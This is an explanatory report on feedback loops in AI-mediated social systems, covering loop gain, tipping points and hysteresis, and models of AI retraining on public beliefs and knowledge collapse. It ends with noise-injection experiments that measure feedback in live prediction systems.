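# Detecting Amplifying and Damping Feedback Early in AI-Mediated Social Systems

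## What is an amplifying loop, and when does it run away?

When people and AI systems respond to each other, the effects of a change can travel back to the place where it began. Hiring is a current case: job seekers use AI tools to send applications in bulk, employers use AI filters to cope with the flood, and applicants whom the filters pass over apply to even more jobs. Daniel Chait, who runs the hiring-software company Greenhouse, calls this an "AI doom loop" in an interview with Royle (2026), in *CEO of the top-rated hiring platform says the job market is so…*

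A feedback loop is a chain of causes in which a change in something comes back to affect that same thing. The feedback is amplifying (many authors write "positive" or "reinforcing") if it pushes the change further in the same direction, and damping ("negative" or "balancing") if it pushes against the change. On Chait's account, the hiring loop amplifies because more applications lead to more filtering, which leads to more applications. Greenhouse has tried to add damping by letting applicants flag one job a month as their top choice. It has also bought an AI voice interviewer that can interview everyone who applies, on the theory that nobody would send out a thousand applications if each one required an interview. Chait says applicants who flag a job are hired at about five times the usual rate. But those applicants are presumably keener and better matched to begin with, so the figure doesn't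 show whether the loop has weakened.

Application counts alone can't show whether there is a loop either. Greenhouse's postings draw about 254 applicants each, and Walker (2026), in *The job application got faster. The job search got worse*, cites figures from the recruiting firm Ashby of roughly 291 applications per hire, up from about 100 in early 2021. A loop could produce that rise, but so could one-click application tools and a weak job market without one, and it takes some arithmetic to tell these explanations apart.

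### Loop gain

Loop gain is the size of a change after one trip round the loop, divided by its size before. Techdirt's *The Infinite Loop Of Algorithmic Pricing On Amazon* (2011) recounts an unusually clear example, which the biologist Michael Eisen noticed that year between two booksellers on Amazon. Once a day, profnath repriced its copy of a book about flies at 0.9983 times its competitor bordeebook's price. Some hours later, bordeebook repriced its own copy at 1.270589 times profnath's new price. The product of the two numbers gives a gain of about 1.27 per day, which doubles the price roughly every three days.

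Gain is a property of the whole loop, not of any one seller's rule. Although profnath's rule undercuts the competition and by itself seems to lower prices, any markup by bordeebook above about 0.17% would have outweighed that undercutting and sent both prices up without limit.

*Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (Anderson, 2011) reports that the price reached $23,698,655.93 on 18 April, when profnath noticed and cut its own price to $106.23. Bordeebook promptly marked its copy up to $134.97, and by 23 April the price had risen to $237.19, because profnath had reset the price without changing the loop's gain. This was a runaway process, meaning one whose growth causes further growth until a limit or something outside the loop stops it.

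Most loops in society also have something pushing on them from outside. The simplest description of both together is

x(t+1) = g·x(t) + u

where x(t) is the quantity of interest in round t (say, the number of bulk applications), g is the loop gain and u is the outside push in each round. Start at zero and push steadily with u = 1. After one round x is 1, after two it is 1 + g, after three it is 1 + g + g², and so on. If g is between 0 and 1, each term is smaller than the one before and the sum approaches 1/(1−g). So the loop multiplies a steady push by 2 when g is 0.5 and by 10 when g is 0.9. At exactly g = 1 nothing fades, and x climbs by the same amount every round for as long as the push lasts. Above 1 the climb accelerates, and it no longer needs the push: at g = 1.05 any disturbance doubles about every 14 rounds.

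Amplifying feedback therefore doesn't always run away. With a gain of 0.9, the loop makes the eventual effect ten times what it would be without it, which may well be harmful, but x still settles. Just below 1, small changes in gain have large effects. A design change that moves the gain from 0.90 to 0.95 doubles the multiplier from 10 to 20, and another increase of 0.05 brings the gain to 1, where x grows without limit.

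The same threshold appears in more elaborate models. *AI Contagion in Social Networks* (Bos and Bosi, 2026) models a society whose members pass information to one another while an AI system feeds them content and retrains on their collective beliefs. The AI system's errors spread among people, people's errors enter the next round of training, and fact-checking or forgetting removes some of the error. The paper proves that the errors die out if and only if a single amplification factor is below one. This factor is a spectral radius, which plays the part of g when several linked quantities change together, here society's error and the AI system's error. The equations are an approximation that holds when beliefs are close to the truth, so they show when small errors start to grow but not how large they eventually get.

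### Damping can destabilise too

A change can also come back reversed, in which case g is negative. At g = −0.5, the effect of a steady push of 1 settles at 1/1.5, or about 0.67, so the loop cancels a third of the push. At g = −1.2, a disturbance of 1 becomes −1.2, then 1.44, then −1.73, because each correction overshoots by more than the last. The linear loop settles only if g lies between −1 and 1.

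Delay makes this kind of failure much easier to stumble into. Suppose a platform's moderators want to hold spam at a target level, and let x be the gap between the actual level and the target. Each week they correct a fraction k of the gap:

x(t+1) = x(t) − k·x(t)

What remains is 1−k times the old gap, so the gap closes for any k between 0 and 2. (Between 1 and 2 the moderators overshoot, but by less each week.) Now suppose that they work from a report that is one week old:

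x(t+1) = x(t) − k·x(t−1)

This version settles only for k between 0 and 1. Solutions in which x changes by a constant factor λ each week must satisfy λ² − λ + k = 0. The two roots multiply to k, and when k exceeds 1/4 they are complex numbers of equal size, √k. In that case x swings back and forth, and the size of the swings changes by a factor of √k each week, so they shrink if k is below 1 and grow if k is above 1.

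At k = 1, starting from a gap of 1 in two successive weeks, the sequence runs 1, 1, 0, −1, −1, 0 and then repeats. At k = 1.5 it runs 1, 1, −0.5, −2, −1.25, 1.75, 3.6, and the swings keep growing. With fresh figures, the same k = 1.5 would have halved the gap every week. So if the data are old, the obvious response to a stubborn problem, correcting harder, can start the oscillation.

Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, argues that a loop's stability matters more than its sign. The argument comes from a chapter, written with Nicolò Pagan and others, that classifies the loops formed when an algorithm's decisions affect its own later inputs. The chapter calls a system stable if it converges to a predictable resting point and unstable if it oscillates or grows without bound. Damping feedback does not guarantee stability. Some writers use "negative feedback loop" for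 any loop with bad results, including the one in which prison cuts people off from credit and so makes reoffending more likely, which systems theory classifies as positive.

One statement in the chapter looks wrong next to the arithmetic above: that positive feedback guarantees instability in linear systems, and only there. The equation x(t+1) = 0.5·x(t) + u is linear, what comes back has the same sign as what went out, and x settles. The conflict is over what counts as feedback. Subtract x(t) from both sides of the general equation and it reads

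x(t+1) − x(t) = (g−1)·x(t) + u

The left side is now the change in x per round, and x has a coefficient of g−1 on the right, which is −0.5 when g = 0.5. This loop is negative if feedback is defined by its net effect on the change, but the same loop is positive, with a gain of 0.5, if feedback is defined by what returns after a trip round the loop. Under the first definition, positive feedback in a linear system always grows. A claim that positive feedback is unstable is therefore hard to assess without knowing how its author defines gain.

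Stability also doesn't guarantee a good result, and Baumann asks whether the resting point is desirable. Speech recognition that works badly for non-native speakers drives some of them away. The next version trains on data with fewer non-native speakers, works worse for those who remain, and drives away more. This loop can stabilize once all the non-native speakers have left.

### Saturation, tipping points and hysteresis

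In the linear equation the gain stays the same however large x becomes, but few real loops work like that. A rumour, for instance, spreads more slowly as fewer people are left who haven't heard it. Engineers call it saturation when the response flattens as the quantity grows.

A rumour's spread can be modelled as x(t+1) = 1.5·x(t)·(1−x(t)), where x is the share of a group passing it on in a given week. When x is 1%, next week's figure is about 1.49%, so the gain is close to 1.5 and the rumour spreads. As x rises, the factor 1−x slows the growth, and x settles at one third. Near that level the gain, given by the slope of the curve, is only 0.5, so small disturbances fade. The loop is therefore unstable near zero but stable near one third. Baumann points out that engineers rely on this effect when they build positive feedback into signal amplifiers. How reassuring this is for a social system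 depends on where the ceiling is, and neither bookseller's program had one.

Curves that are steep in the middle and flat at both ends can have two resting points, and a system with two resting points can jump between them. A tipping point is the value of a condition at which a small further change moves the system to a different lasting state. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) describes such threshold effects as common in societies and gives the example of a modest improvement in someone's capabilities, which may put a new action within reach.

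Undoing a shift often takes a larger reversal of conditions than the change that caused it, a property called hysteresis. A version of the hiring loop with invented numbers shows how this happens. Some share of applicants will send bulk applications whatever anyone else does. If at least half of all applicants sent bulk applications in the previous round, employers stop reading ordinary applications carefully, and a further 40% of applicants start sending in bulk too.

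| Share who apply in bulk regardless | Lasting total, if bulk applying was rare before | Lasting total, if bulk applying was common before |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 30% | 30% | 70% |
| 49% | 49% | 89% |
| 50% | 90% | 90% |

If the regardless share rises from 49% to 50%, the total jumps from 49% to 90%. Returning the regardless share to 49% lowers the total only to 89%, still well above the half that keeps everyone else applying in bulk. The total doesn't drop below half, and the extra applicants don't stop, until the regardless share falls below 10%, so undoing the effect of a one-point rise takes a fall of more than 40 points.

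Below the threshold in this example, adding or removing one bulk applicant changes nobody else's behaviour. Someone who nudged the system at 45% would therefore measure a loop gain of zero and get no warning of the jump. Some smoother systems recover more slowly from disturbances as they approach a tipping point, an effect called critical slowing down, but here the response stays flat until the threshold.

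### Finding loops early

This report's research question comes from *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024), a study mostly by researchers at Google. Its chapter on cooperation treats runaway processes as a general phenomenon, with examples including the peacock's tail, which grew through the preferences of peahens, and the flash crash of May 2010, when US stocks lost about a trillion dollars in fifteen minutes and then recovered most of it. Gabriel and colleagues expect many opportunities for amplifying loops among AI assistants, their users and other algorithms. The system will be complex, so the conditions that set off a loop may not be obvious, and the assistants are likely to speed up cultural change.

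They therefore foresee research on how to identify amplifying loops early, and on "which capabilities and deployments dampen runaway processes and which ones amplify them". They also want circuit breakers, which are rules that pause or slow a system once a measured quantity crosses a set limit. They argue for circuit breakers partly because human cooperation may show hysteresis. If it does, a small worsening of social conditions could make a population stop cooperating, and restoring the old conditions would not be enough to bring cooperation back.

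Some runaway loops are welcome. Gabriel and colleagues cite evidence that economically useful ideas are becoming harder to find, and suggest that AI assistants could speed up discovery. New ideas would enter the training data of later assistants, which would help people find more ideas, and the gains would compound. In the terms used above, the growing difficulty of finding ideas is a form of damping, and the hope is that the loop through the assistants outweighs it. Gabriel and colleagues want such processes "suitably bounded", which seems right. But because some growth is welcome, a gain above 1 isn't enough reason for a monitor to raise an alarm, and somebody has to decide which quantities people would like to see grow.

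*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sets out a closely related agenda and shares several authors with the earlier study, including Gabriel. It covers more kinds of instability, including cycles, chaos and abrupt changes in overall behaviour when new agents join a system. Hammond and colleagues want researchers to identify which conditions produce these dynamics, and then to monitor and stabilise the dynamics. For safety-critical areas, they suggest that regulators could require pauses, a return to earlier strategies when behaviour crosses a threshold, or limits on how often systems learn and how many may interact. They acknowledge that most work so far concerns small, abstract games with simple learning algorithms.

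Early detection matters because a process becomes harder to remedy as it grows, and the difficulty can jump after a tipping point. But the early rounds are also the least informative. A loop with a gain of 1.05 and a steady push of 1 produces the values 1, 2.05, 3.15 and 4.31, while one with a gain of 0.9 and a push of 1.2 produces 1.2, 2.28, 3.25 and 4.13. With any noise in the data, nobody could tell these apart, yet by round 50 the stable loop is at about 12 and the unstable one at about 209.

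Deliberate disturbances help, but a gain near 1 takes many trials to measure. If x varies at random from round to round by about as much as the disturbance the experimenter adds, distinguishing a gain of 0.95 from one of 1.05 at the usual two standard errors takes around 400 independent trials.

Checking decisions one at a time doesn't solve the problem. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* cites a 2018 study of predictive policing by Ensign and colleagues, in which sending more police to an area produces more observed crime there, so the model sends more police. The loop can run away even if the observed crime accurately reflects the underlying rate wherever officers go, and an audit of those records would find nothing false.

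Strong loops are easy to see but leave little time to respond. A loop may also be strong only at first. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) describes systems that combine amplifying feedback in the short term with damping in the long term, and gives the example of a misread vaccine study that sets off an emotional discussion in a social media group. If such a post gained 30% a day and the correction took a week to arrive, the post would have grown more than sixfold by then. Rounds can be far shorter than a day among automated systems, and Hammond and colleagues note that competition pushes firms towards trading agents that act much faster than the people overseeing them. At a gain of 2, ten rounds multiply a disturbance by about a thousand. People would have more than two months to notice and respond if each round took a week, but only ten seconds if each took a second.

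## How can a loop be mapped and its threshold calculated?

Modellers have to decide what is in a loop before they can calculate its gain. They usually do this with a causal loop diagram, a drawing of how quantities affect one another. They write down the quantities that can rise or fall, draw an arrow from each one to whatever it affects directly, and mark every arrow with a plus or a minus. A plus means that an increase in the first quantity raises the second above what it would otherwise have been, and a minus means that the increase lowers it. A feedback loop appears as a path of arrows that leads back to its start.

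Suppose that more capable AI systems cause more harmful incidents (+), incidents anger voters (+), voters' anger leads to stricter rules (+), and stricter rules slow the growth of capabilities (−). An increase in capabilities comes back as a decrease, so this loop damps. Suppose also that more capable systems earn companies more revenue (+), revenue pays for lobbying (+), lobbying weakens the rules (−), and stricter rules slow the growth of capabilities (−). An increase in capabilities now comes back as a further increase, so this second loop amplifies. Each minus sign reverses the direction of the change, and two reversals cancel. A loop therefore amplifies if it has an even number of minus signs, including zero, and damps if it has an odd number.

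The rule doesn't depend on how the modeller names the variables. If "strict rules" becomes "lax rules", both arrows touching it change sign, so an even count of negative arrows stays even. *Stability of AI Governance Systems* (Lai, Liang and Huang, 2026) makes the same point about its equations for public trust in AI-run services and controversies over those services. Replacing trust with its opposite flips the signs of both links between the two variables and leaves the stability condition unchanged.

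Signs are easy to get wrong. *How Well Can AI Build SD Models?* (2025) tested whether language models could extract loops from text, and its error log shows that GPT-4o, a 2024 model, put wrong signs on single loops of five, seven and eight variables. One wrong sign makes an amplifying loop appear damping on the map. Leaving out an arrow can be just as misleading. Without the lobbying loop, for example, the map above would show regulation as purely damping.

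### Direction without strength

A diagram shows the direction of each effect but not its size. A loop's gain is the product of the strengths of its links, where a link's strength is the fraction of a proportional change that it passes on. If each of the four links in the lobbying loop passes on 80% of a change, the gain is 0.8⁴, or about 0.41, and the change shrinks with each pass around the loop. If each link passes on 110%, the gain is about 1.46 and the change grows with each pass. Small errors in estimating the links also multiply. If a four-link loop has a true gain of 1, misjudging every link by 10% in the same direction gives an estimate of 0.66 or 1.46.

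Modellers turn a diagram into a forecast by building a system-dynamics model. They treat some quantities as stocks that accumulate, write an equation for each arrow, put in numbers and run the model forward in time. *Human-Guided, AI-Accelerated System Dynamics via Pipeline Algebra* (Reinholtz, 2025) describes this conversion as labour-intensive and proposes using language models for parts of it. Software can speed up writing the equations, but someone still has to find the numbers to put in them.

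*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) is unusually open about where its numbers come from. It simulates six AI providers, 51 consumer segments, four types of funder and a regulator over 40 rounds, which represent about 3.3 years. It models groups of actors separately, whereas a textbook system-dynamics model would pool them into stocks, but both kinds of model need the same kinds of inputs. It bases its market growth of 3% a month on an S&P Global figure of 40% a year. It labels the sizes of the consumer groups, how far users trust leaderboards (from 0.25 to 0.85) and the base rate of incidents as assumptions. The assumed base rate is 20% per provider per round, which implies about 48 incidents in a run.

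Only the market growth rate comes from an outside source. The figures for incidents and for whom people believe are guesses. In the regulation map, growth is on the amplifying side and incidents drive the damping side, so the model can't be used to determine which side is stronger.

Some authors respond by expecting less of such models. Basir (2025), in *The Social Responsibility Stack*, recommends using them to find the important feedback pathways and the points where a system is sensitive, and says they needn't be fully predictive. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) calls for maps of which loops amplify or dampen harm, so that regulators can find places where a small intervention has a large effect. That is a reasonable use of a map, but finding those places requires some idea of how strong the links are.

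### Which loop is in charge?

When several loops act on the same quantity, their relative strength can change as the quantity grows. Modellers call the loop with the most influence at a given moment the dominant one, and the standard example is logistic growth. Suppose an AI assistant spreads through a company because people copy their colleagues. With x as the share of staff who use it and r as the rate of copying, the number of new users per week, as a share of staff, is

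growth = r·x·(1−x)

This formula contains an amplifying loop and a damping loop. Each additional user gives others one more person to copy, which adds r(1−x) to growth, but also leaves one fewer person to recruit, which subtracts r·x. The two effects are equal when x is one half, so the amplifying loop dominates until half the staff have adopted the assistant, and the damping loop dominates after that.

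The gain from one week to the next is 1 + r(1−2x), where x is the share of staff who use the assistant. With r = 0.1, the gain falls from 1.08 at 10% use to 1 at 50% and 0.92 at 90%, without any change to rules or settings.

The damping loop is hard to detect early because it barely slows growth at first. At 5% adoption, growth is still 95% of what it would be with no ceiling, and a few weeks of noisy data won't reveal the 5% difference. A forecaster has to get the ceiling from a source other than the growth curve, such as a count of the staff.

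### Calculating a threshold for two linked quantities

The model by Bos and Bosi, in which an AI system retrains on the beliefs of a society that it informs, has a threshold that can be worked out by hand. It tracks two quantities. Society's average error in round t is e(t), and the AI system's error is q(t). Both measure how far a set of beliefs is from the truth, using Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the gap between two probability distributions. The rest of the model consists of five parameters:

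| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| α | the factor by which conversation, resharing and ranking multiply errors in each round |
| δ | the share of errors that people drop in each round by checking or forgetting |
| μ | the share of people's information that comes from AI |
| κ | the share of the AI's error that a filter removes before it reaches people |
| γ | the weight of old data in each retraining, with 1−γ on new content from society |

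The equations are

e(t+1) = m·e(t) + b·q(t)

q(t+1) = (1−γ)·e(t) + γ·q(t)

where m = (1−δ)(1−μ)α is the part of society's error that survives a round of human conversation, and b = (1−δ)μ(1−κ) is the part of the AI's error that gets through to people and survives their checking. In matrix form, the rows are (m, b) and (1−γ, γ).

After enough rounds, the ratio of e to q settles down, and from then on both change by the same factor λ per round, which is the spectral radius. Putting λ into both equations and eliminating e and q leaves

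(λ−m)(λ−γ) = b(1−γ)

The system is on the threshold when λ = 1. Then 1−γ cancels from both sides, leaving 1−m = b, or m + b = 1. If m + b is below 1, the left side is larger than the right at λ = 1 and at every greater λ, so no solution grows and errors die out. If m + b is above 1, errors grow.

With α = 1.2, δ = 0.1, μ = 0.3 and no filter, m = 0.9 × 0.7 × 1.2 = 0.756 and b = 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. If the AI never retrains, its error stays at some fixed q. Society's error then stays bounded because m is below 1, and it settles at b/(1−m) times q, or about 1.11q.

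If the AI retrains, m + b is 1.026 and errors grow. Society's error is about 11% higher than the AI's, so retraining makes the AI worse, which makes society worse again. To stop the growth, a filter has to reduce b to 0.244, which requires a κ of about 0.10. People could also stop it by dropping 12.3% of errors per round instead of 10%.

The threshold does not depend on γ, but γ still affects how fast errors grow. In the unfiltered case, errors double about every 41 rounds if γ = 0.5 and about every 94 if γ = 0.9. Slower retraining slows this growth but does not stop it.

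A filter that only just reaches the threshold still achieves little, so stability alone is a poor target for a regulator. With κ = 0.10 and γ = 0.5, an error takes about a thousand rounds to halve, compared with about eight rounds if κ = 0.5. The model also adds no new errors after the start, so errors in the stable case vanish completely. If each retraining added a new error of size 1, the AI's error would settle at about 4.5 with the stronger filter and at nearly 490 with the weaker one.

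The threshold between growth and decay doesn't depend on who listens to whom. Bos and Bosi show that in a society split into like-minded clusters, local errors last longer and add up to more harm over any limited period, but the threshold doesn't change. They also show that when a few platforms or accounts hold most of the influence, filtering those few works better than spreading the same effort evenly.

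### Does more AI make the system less stable?

Bos and Bosi say that heavier reliance on AI calls for stronger filtering. Their threshold suggests otherwise. Written out in full,

m + b = (1−δ)·[(1−μ)·α + μ·(1−κ)]

Differentiating with respect to μ gives (1−δ)(1−κ−α), which is negative whenever α is greater than 1−κ. In the worked case α is 1.2 and 1−κ can't exceed 1, so a larger AI share always lowers the sum:

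| AI share μ | m | b, no filter | m + b | Smallest filter κ that stops growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.972 | 0.09 | 1.062 | 0.69 |
| 0.2 | 0.864 | 0.18 | 1.044 | 0.24 |
| 0.3 | 0.756 | 0.27 | 1.026 | 0.10 |
| 0.4 | 0.648 | 0.36 | 1.008 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.540 | 0.45 | 0.990 | none |

Bos and Bosi acknowledge that the spectral radius can move either way as μ rises. Their narrower claim about filters is that the required κ rises with μ wherever society would be stable without AI (where (1−δ)α is below 1). The formula for κ slopes upwards in that region, but all of its values there are negative, and Bos and Bosi set negative values to zero. So no filter is needed there at any level of AI use.

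This is because the sum m + b is a weighted average of (1−δ)α, the gain of human conversation alone, and (1−δ)(1−κ), which is always below 1. If the first number is also below 1, so is the average. In this model, AI therefore can't destabilise a society that was stable without it. A filter is needed only if people's own conversation already makes errors grow, and a weaker filter is enough as AI replaces more of that conversation.

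That isn't much of an argument for more AI, because the result comes from an assumption about which channel amplifies errors more. In the model, resharing and ranking multiply errors from people by α, while errors straight from the AI get a multiplier of 1 before checking. If platforms boosted AI content more than human content, a larger AI share would raise the sum.

The original claim could still hold if, as in another part of the paper, people choose how much effort to put into checking and check less when AI content is more common and less accurate. Suppose α = 1.05 and μ = 0.3, with no filter. If people drop 10% of errors per round, m + b is 0.93 and errors die out. If heavy use of unreliable AI cuts that to 3%, the sum is 1.004 and errors grow. In the paper's equations, the loss of checking depends on μ multiplied by q, so it disappears when the AI is nearly accurate. This suggests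 that errors could die out in a society after a small error but grow after a large one. Bos and Bosi solve for people's checking while holding q fixed, so their threshold doesn't capture this.

In a linear model, the size of an error doesn't affect whether the loop amplifies or damps it. Lai and colleagues, whose model of trust and controversy has a spectral-radius condition, note that only a change in the parameters can move their system from stable to unstable; a shock can't. In models with thresholds, the size of an error can matter. In *Epistemic Capital and Two-Trap Growth in the AI Era* (Nguyen, 2026), AI-generated content contaminates shared knowledge and creates two irreversible traps, one of them in society's ability to tell new knowledge from derivative work.

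The linear form also omits some damping. When people with opposite errors talk, their errors partly cancel, but these equations measure error with Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative, so errors can only add up. The equations also set no upper limit on error, because they describe only small errors.

The larger problem is that Bos and Bosi don't estimate any of the five parameters. Surveys or browsing records could give a rough μ, and AI developers presumably know something close to γ. But α and δ have no measured values, and the result is very sensitive to them. With an α of 1.15 instead of 1.2, the worked case is stable without any filter. Lai and colleagues likewise say that the parameters of their trust equation still need to be estimated empirically. For now, these thresholds are more useful for deciding what to measure than for classifying any real society.

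### Two models with different thresholds

Other economists have modelled AI and collective knowledge and found thresholds in other places. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) starts from almost the same loop. People average their beliefs with their contacts' beliefs and with an AI's output, and the AI retrains on what people believe. But nothing in this loop multiplies or removes errors. In Bos and Bosi's notation, this means α = 1, δ = 0 and κ = 0, so m + b is exactly 1. Beliefs always converge to a consensus, and the question is how far that consensus is from the average of everyone's original information.

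Segregation alone gives the majority too much influence on the consensus. Suppose the majority is twice as large as the minority, and people are five times as likely to be connected to someone in their own group as to someone in the other. By the paper's formulas, the majority then has about 76% of the influence on the consensus, although it has only 67% of the people and thus of the information. An AI that trains on current beliefs picks up this imbalance and feeds it back.

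The paper's threshold is a critical retraining speed. If the AI updates faster than this, essentially no way of weighting the two groups in its training data improves on having no AI across the whole range of segregation and reliance studied. Below that speed, some weightings do. In Bos and Bosi, by contrast, the corresponding parameter, γ, has no effect on the threshold. The two results are compatible because they concern different outcomes. Slower retraining can't stop errors from growing if m + b is above 1, but it can affect whose errors survive when the total neither grows nor shrinks.

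The test is demanding, though, because a weighting has to help at every combination of reliance on AI in the two groups. An AI that fails it may still improve learning in a particular society. The result about design may be more practical. Separate AI systems improve learning on every topic compared with no AI when each system trains on beliefs about one topic and the group that knows that topic relies on it most. Replacing them with a single global system makes learning worse on at least one topic.

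*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) looks at effort instead of errors. When people work out a problem for themselves, they solve it and also add a little to general knowledge, as when a programmer fixes a bug and posts the solution. General knowledge makes effort more worthwhile, so the two amplify each other. Good personal advice from an AI gives people less reason to make that effort, so general knowledge shrinks.

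Whether it can shrink to nothing depends on the elasticity of effort, which is the percentage by which effort changes when the return to it changes by 1%. The paper's condition for a self-sustaining collapse is an elasticity above 4. This number comes from comparing two rates when the stock of knowledge, X, is close to zero:

- The effort needed to keep the stock from shrinking is proportional to X², because the world keeps changing and old knowledge goes out of date.
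- The return to effort is proportional to the square root of X, so the effort that people actually make is proportional to X raised to half the elasticity.

With an elasticity of 6, actual effort is proportional to X³. Halving the stock then cuts actual effort to an eighth but the effort needed only to a quarter, so the stock shrinks further. With an elasticity of 2, halving the stock cuts actual effort to a half, which is more than the quarter needed, so the stock recovers.

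Above an elasticity of 4, there can be a second threshold, in the accuracy of the AI's advice. Below that accuracy, a society with plenty of general knowledge keeps most of it, while one that starts below a tipping point loses it all. Above it, the high-knowledge state disappears and general knowledge collapses in every society. The system shows hysteresis, so making the AI slightly less accurate again doesn't help once the stock of knowledge has fallen below the tipping point. A summary from the MIT Stone Center therefore describes a policy that begins with a temporary moratorium on agentic AI to rebuild public knowledge, followed by a permanent cap on the AI's accuracy.

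That remedy is drastic, and the condition it depends on may not hold. An elasticity of 4 means that a 10% fall in the return to effort cuts effort by about a third. The paper says that effort is likely to be less elastic where institutions impose a minimum, such as the years of training that doctors need. Its main model also assumes that AI adds nothing to general knowledge, although its introduction credits AI with helping scientists design new proteins. When the authors let AI generate some knowledge without human effort, a collapsed society keeps some general knowledge.

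*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026), a critique of the model, argues that catastrophe isn't guaranteed and includes measuring the elasticity in its research agenda. It also cites a 25% decline in public knowledge sharing on the programming site Stack Overflow. The decline fits the model, but researchers can't calculate the elasticity from it without also knowing how much the return to posting fell.

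## How can an experiment measure feedback in a live system?

The gains in these models are mostly guesses. A company that runs a live AI system can measure some of them because it can change the system's outputs at random.

*Teaching Statistics at Google Scale* (Chamandy, Muralidharan and Wager, 2015) describes a feedback loop that a search company might want to catch. One team builds a classifier that scores how commercial a search query is, using the price advertisers pay per click as an input. A second team hears of the classifier and starts fetching more candidate ads for queries with high scores. Each team's choice is reasonable on its own, but more ads now compete for the same space, which raises the price per click and leads the classifier to score the query even higher.

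### Why correlation doesn't show feedback

Comparing today's scores with tomorrow's isn't enough to measure feedback, because scores can persist without it. A query about car insurance is commercial on both days, whether or not anybody uses the score. Suppose that scores have a standard deviation of 2 across queries on each day, and that today's score predicts tomorrow's with a typical error of 0.5. A line fitted through the points then has a slope of about 0.97. Interpreted as a loop gain, that slope would put the system just short of runaway growth, but a system with no feedback could produce the same numbers.

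To measure feedback, an experiment must estimate what tomorrow's score would have been if today's had been different. *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (Wager, Chamandy and colleagues, 2013) defines feedback as the difference between the prediction a system makes and the one it would have made if it had never published its earlier prediction. Nobody can observe both for the same query, but an experiment can estimate the difference by randomly changing the published predictions for many queries.

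### Noise injection

The method, called noise injection, has three steps:

1. Compute today's prediction ŷ for each item, draw a random number ν for each, and publish ŷ + ν.
2. Record the system's next prediction for each item.
3. Regress the next predictions on ν. The slope, β, is the estimated feedback.

If the feedback is linear, then

next prediction = baseline + β·(ŷ + ν)

where the baseline is what the system would have predicted without feedback. Since ν is random, it has no connection to the baseline or to ŷ. It can affect the next prediction only if something in the world responded to the published number. So β is the loop gain of an item acting on itself over one period.

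The standard error of the slope is roughly

s / (σ·√n)

where s is the standard deviation of the natural noise, σ that of the added noise, and n the number of items. With s = 0.5, σ = 0.25 and 100,000 items, it is about 0.006, so a slope of 0.02 stands out clearly.

Natural noise here means the variation that today's raw prediction doesn't explain. If an analyst ignored the raw prediction, the noise would be the full spread of 2 and the standard error would be 0.025, large enough to hide a slope of 0.02. Wager and colleagues therefore estimate the usual next prediction for each value of today's prediction and subtract it from the actual one.

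Adding more noise to the predictions gives a more precise estimate of the feedback but makes the predictions worse in the meantime. Chamandy and colleagues simulated a year of weekly predictions with a feedback slope of 0.3, and used each week's estimate to subtract the feedback from the next prediction. Added noise of 0.7 worked about best. With noise of 1.3, the early predictions were poor and the later ones were not steady enough to make up for it.

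The main advantage of noise injection is that nobody has to know how the feedback loop works, or even suspect a particular one. But the noise has to reach everyone who uses the predictions. Chamandy and colleagues keep the noise secret and give other teams only the noisy scores. If a team acted on the raw scores, its part of the feedback wouldn't depend on ν, and the regression would miss it.

### Curved feedback and the pilot

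Feedback is often nonlinear. For example, the ads team might fetch extra ads only for scores above zero. The feedback term β·(ŷ + ν) then becomes f(ŷ + ν), where f is an unknown function that may have jumps.

To estimate f, the analyst compares items with the same raw prediction but different noise. For example, two queries might both have a raw score of −0.1, with one published at −0.2 and the other at 0.1. If only the second gets extra ads, its next score will tend to be higher, and the difference between the two next scores estimates the jump in f at zero. A single regression combines comparisons like this across all scores to fit the whole curve. Because the regression uses only differences, it can't detect a boost that raises every prediction equally, so Wager and colleagues set the average feedback to zero.

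Wager and colleagues ran their pilot on a classifier from a working search engine. Engineers were about to connect it more closely to other predictive systems and wanted early warning of harmful feedback loops. The pilot used simulated feedback, which the researchers added to half of about 100,000 data points from real logs. They used the other half to fit the classifier. About six rules raised an input to the classifier by a random amount if that input was already high and the last published prediction was above zero. The researchers ran the simulation for five periods with added noise of 0.1.

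The method recovered the general shape of the feedback, even though the rules broke its assumption that feedback depends only on the published prediction. That is encouraging, but the analysts had been told where to look for a jump, and the pilot doesn't show that the method can find an unknown loop in live traffic.

### When is randomness necessary?

One step in a feedback loop is the prediction's effect on what people do next. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) studies this step alone. For example, if a lender predicts that someone will default and charges them more interest, default becomes more likely. Could the lender learn the size of this effect from its own records?

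In general it can't if the model is deterministic, meaning that applicants with the same features always get the same prediction. Suppose an outcome y depends on one feature x and on the prediction p:

y = a·x + α·p

If the model always sets p = x, the records show only y = (a + α)·x. They would be the same whether predictions had no effect (a = 1, α = 0) or accounted for half the outcome (a = 0.5, α = 0.5), so collecting more data under the same rule can't distinguish the two cases.

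Random noise in p separates the two. The paper's condition is that, for every kind of applicant, the old model must have had some chance of making any prediction a new model might make. Noise of at most one point therefore supports conclusions only about models that differ slightly from the old one.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that two other conditions can replace the noise, provided that the effects of x and p add up. One is that the model is more complicated than the direct link between x and y. If p depends on x² and the direct link is a straight line, any curve in the outcomes must come from p. The other is that predictions fall into categories, such as "accept" and "refuse". If everything else changes smoothly, a sudden jump in outcomes at the cutoff must come from the prediction. A lender that can't randomise can use these conditions, but it must then rely on assumptions about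 how borrowers behave instead of an experiment.

The paper also tests the idea on US census data with simulated effects. When the original model was deterministic and linear, adding its predictions to the learner's inputs made forecasts for a new model worse. Adding noise to those predictions let the learner do about as well as one trained directly on the new model's data. All of this requires a record of the system's predictions, which public datasets rarely include.

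### Effects that return through other items

Noise injection relates each item's next prediction to the noise added to that item, so it misses effects that return through other items or people, even though these can make up most of the feedback.

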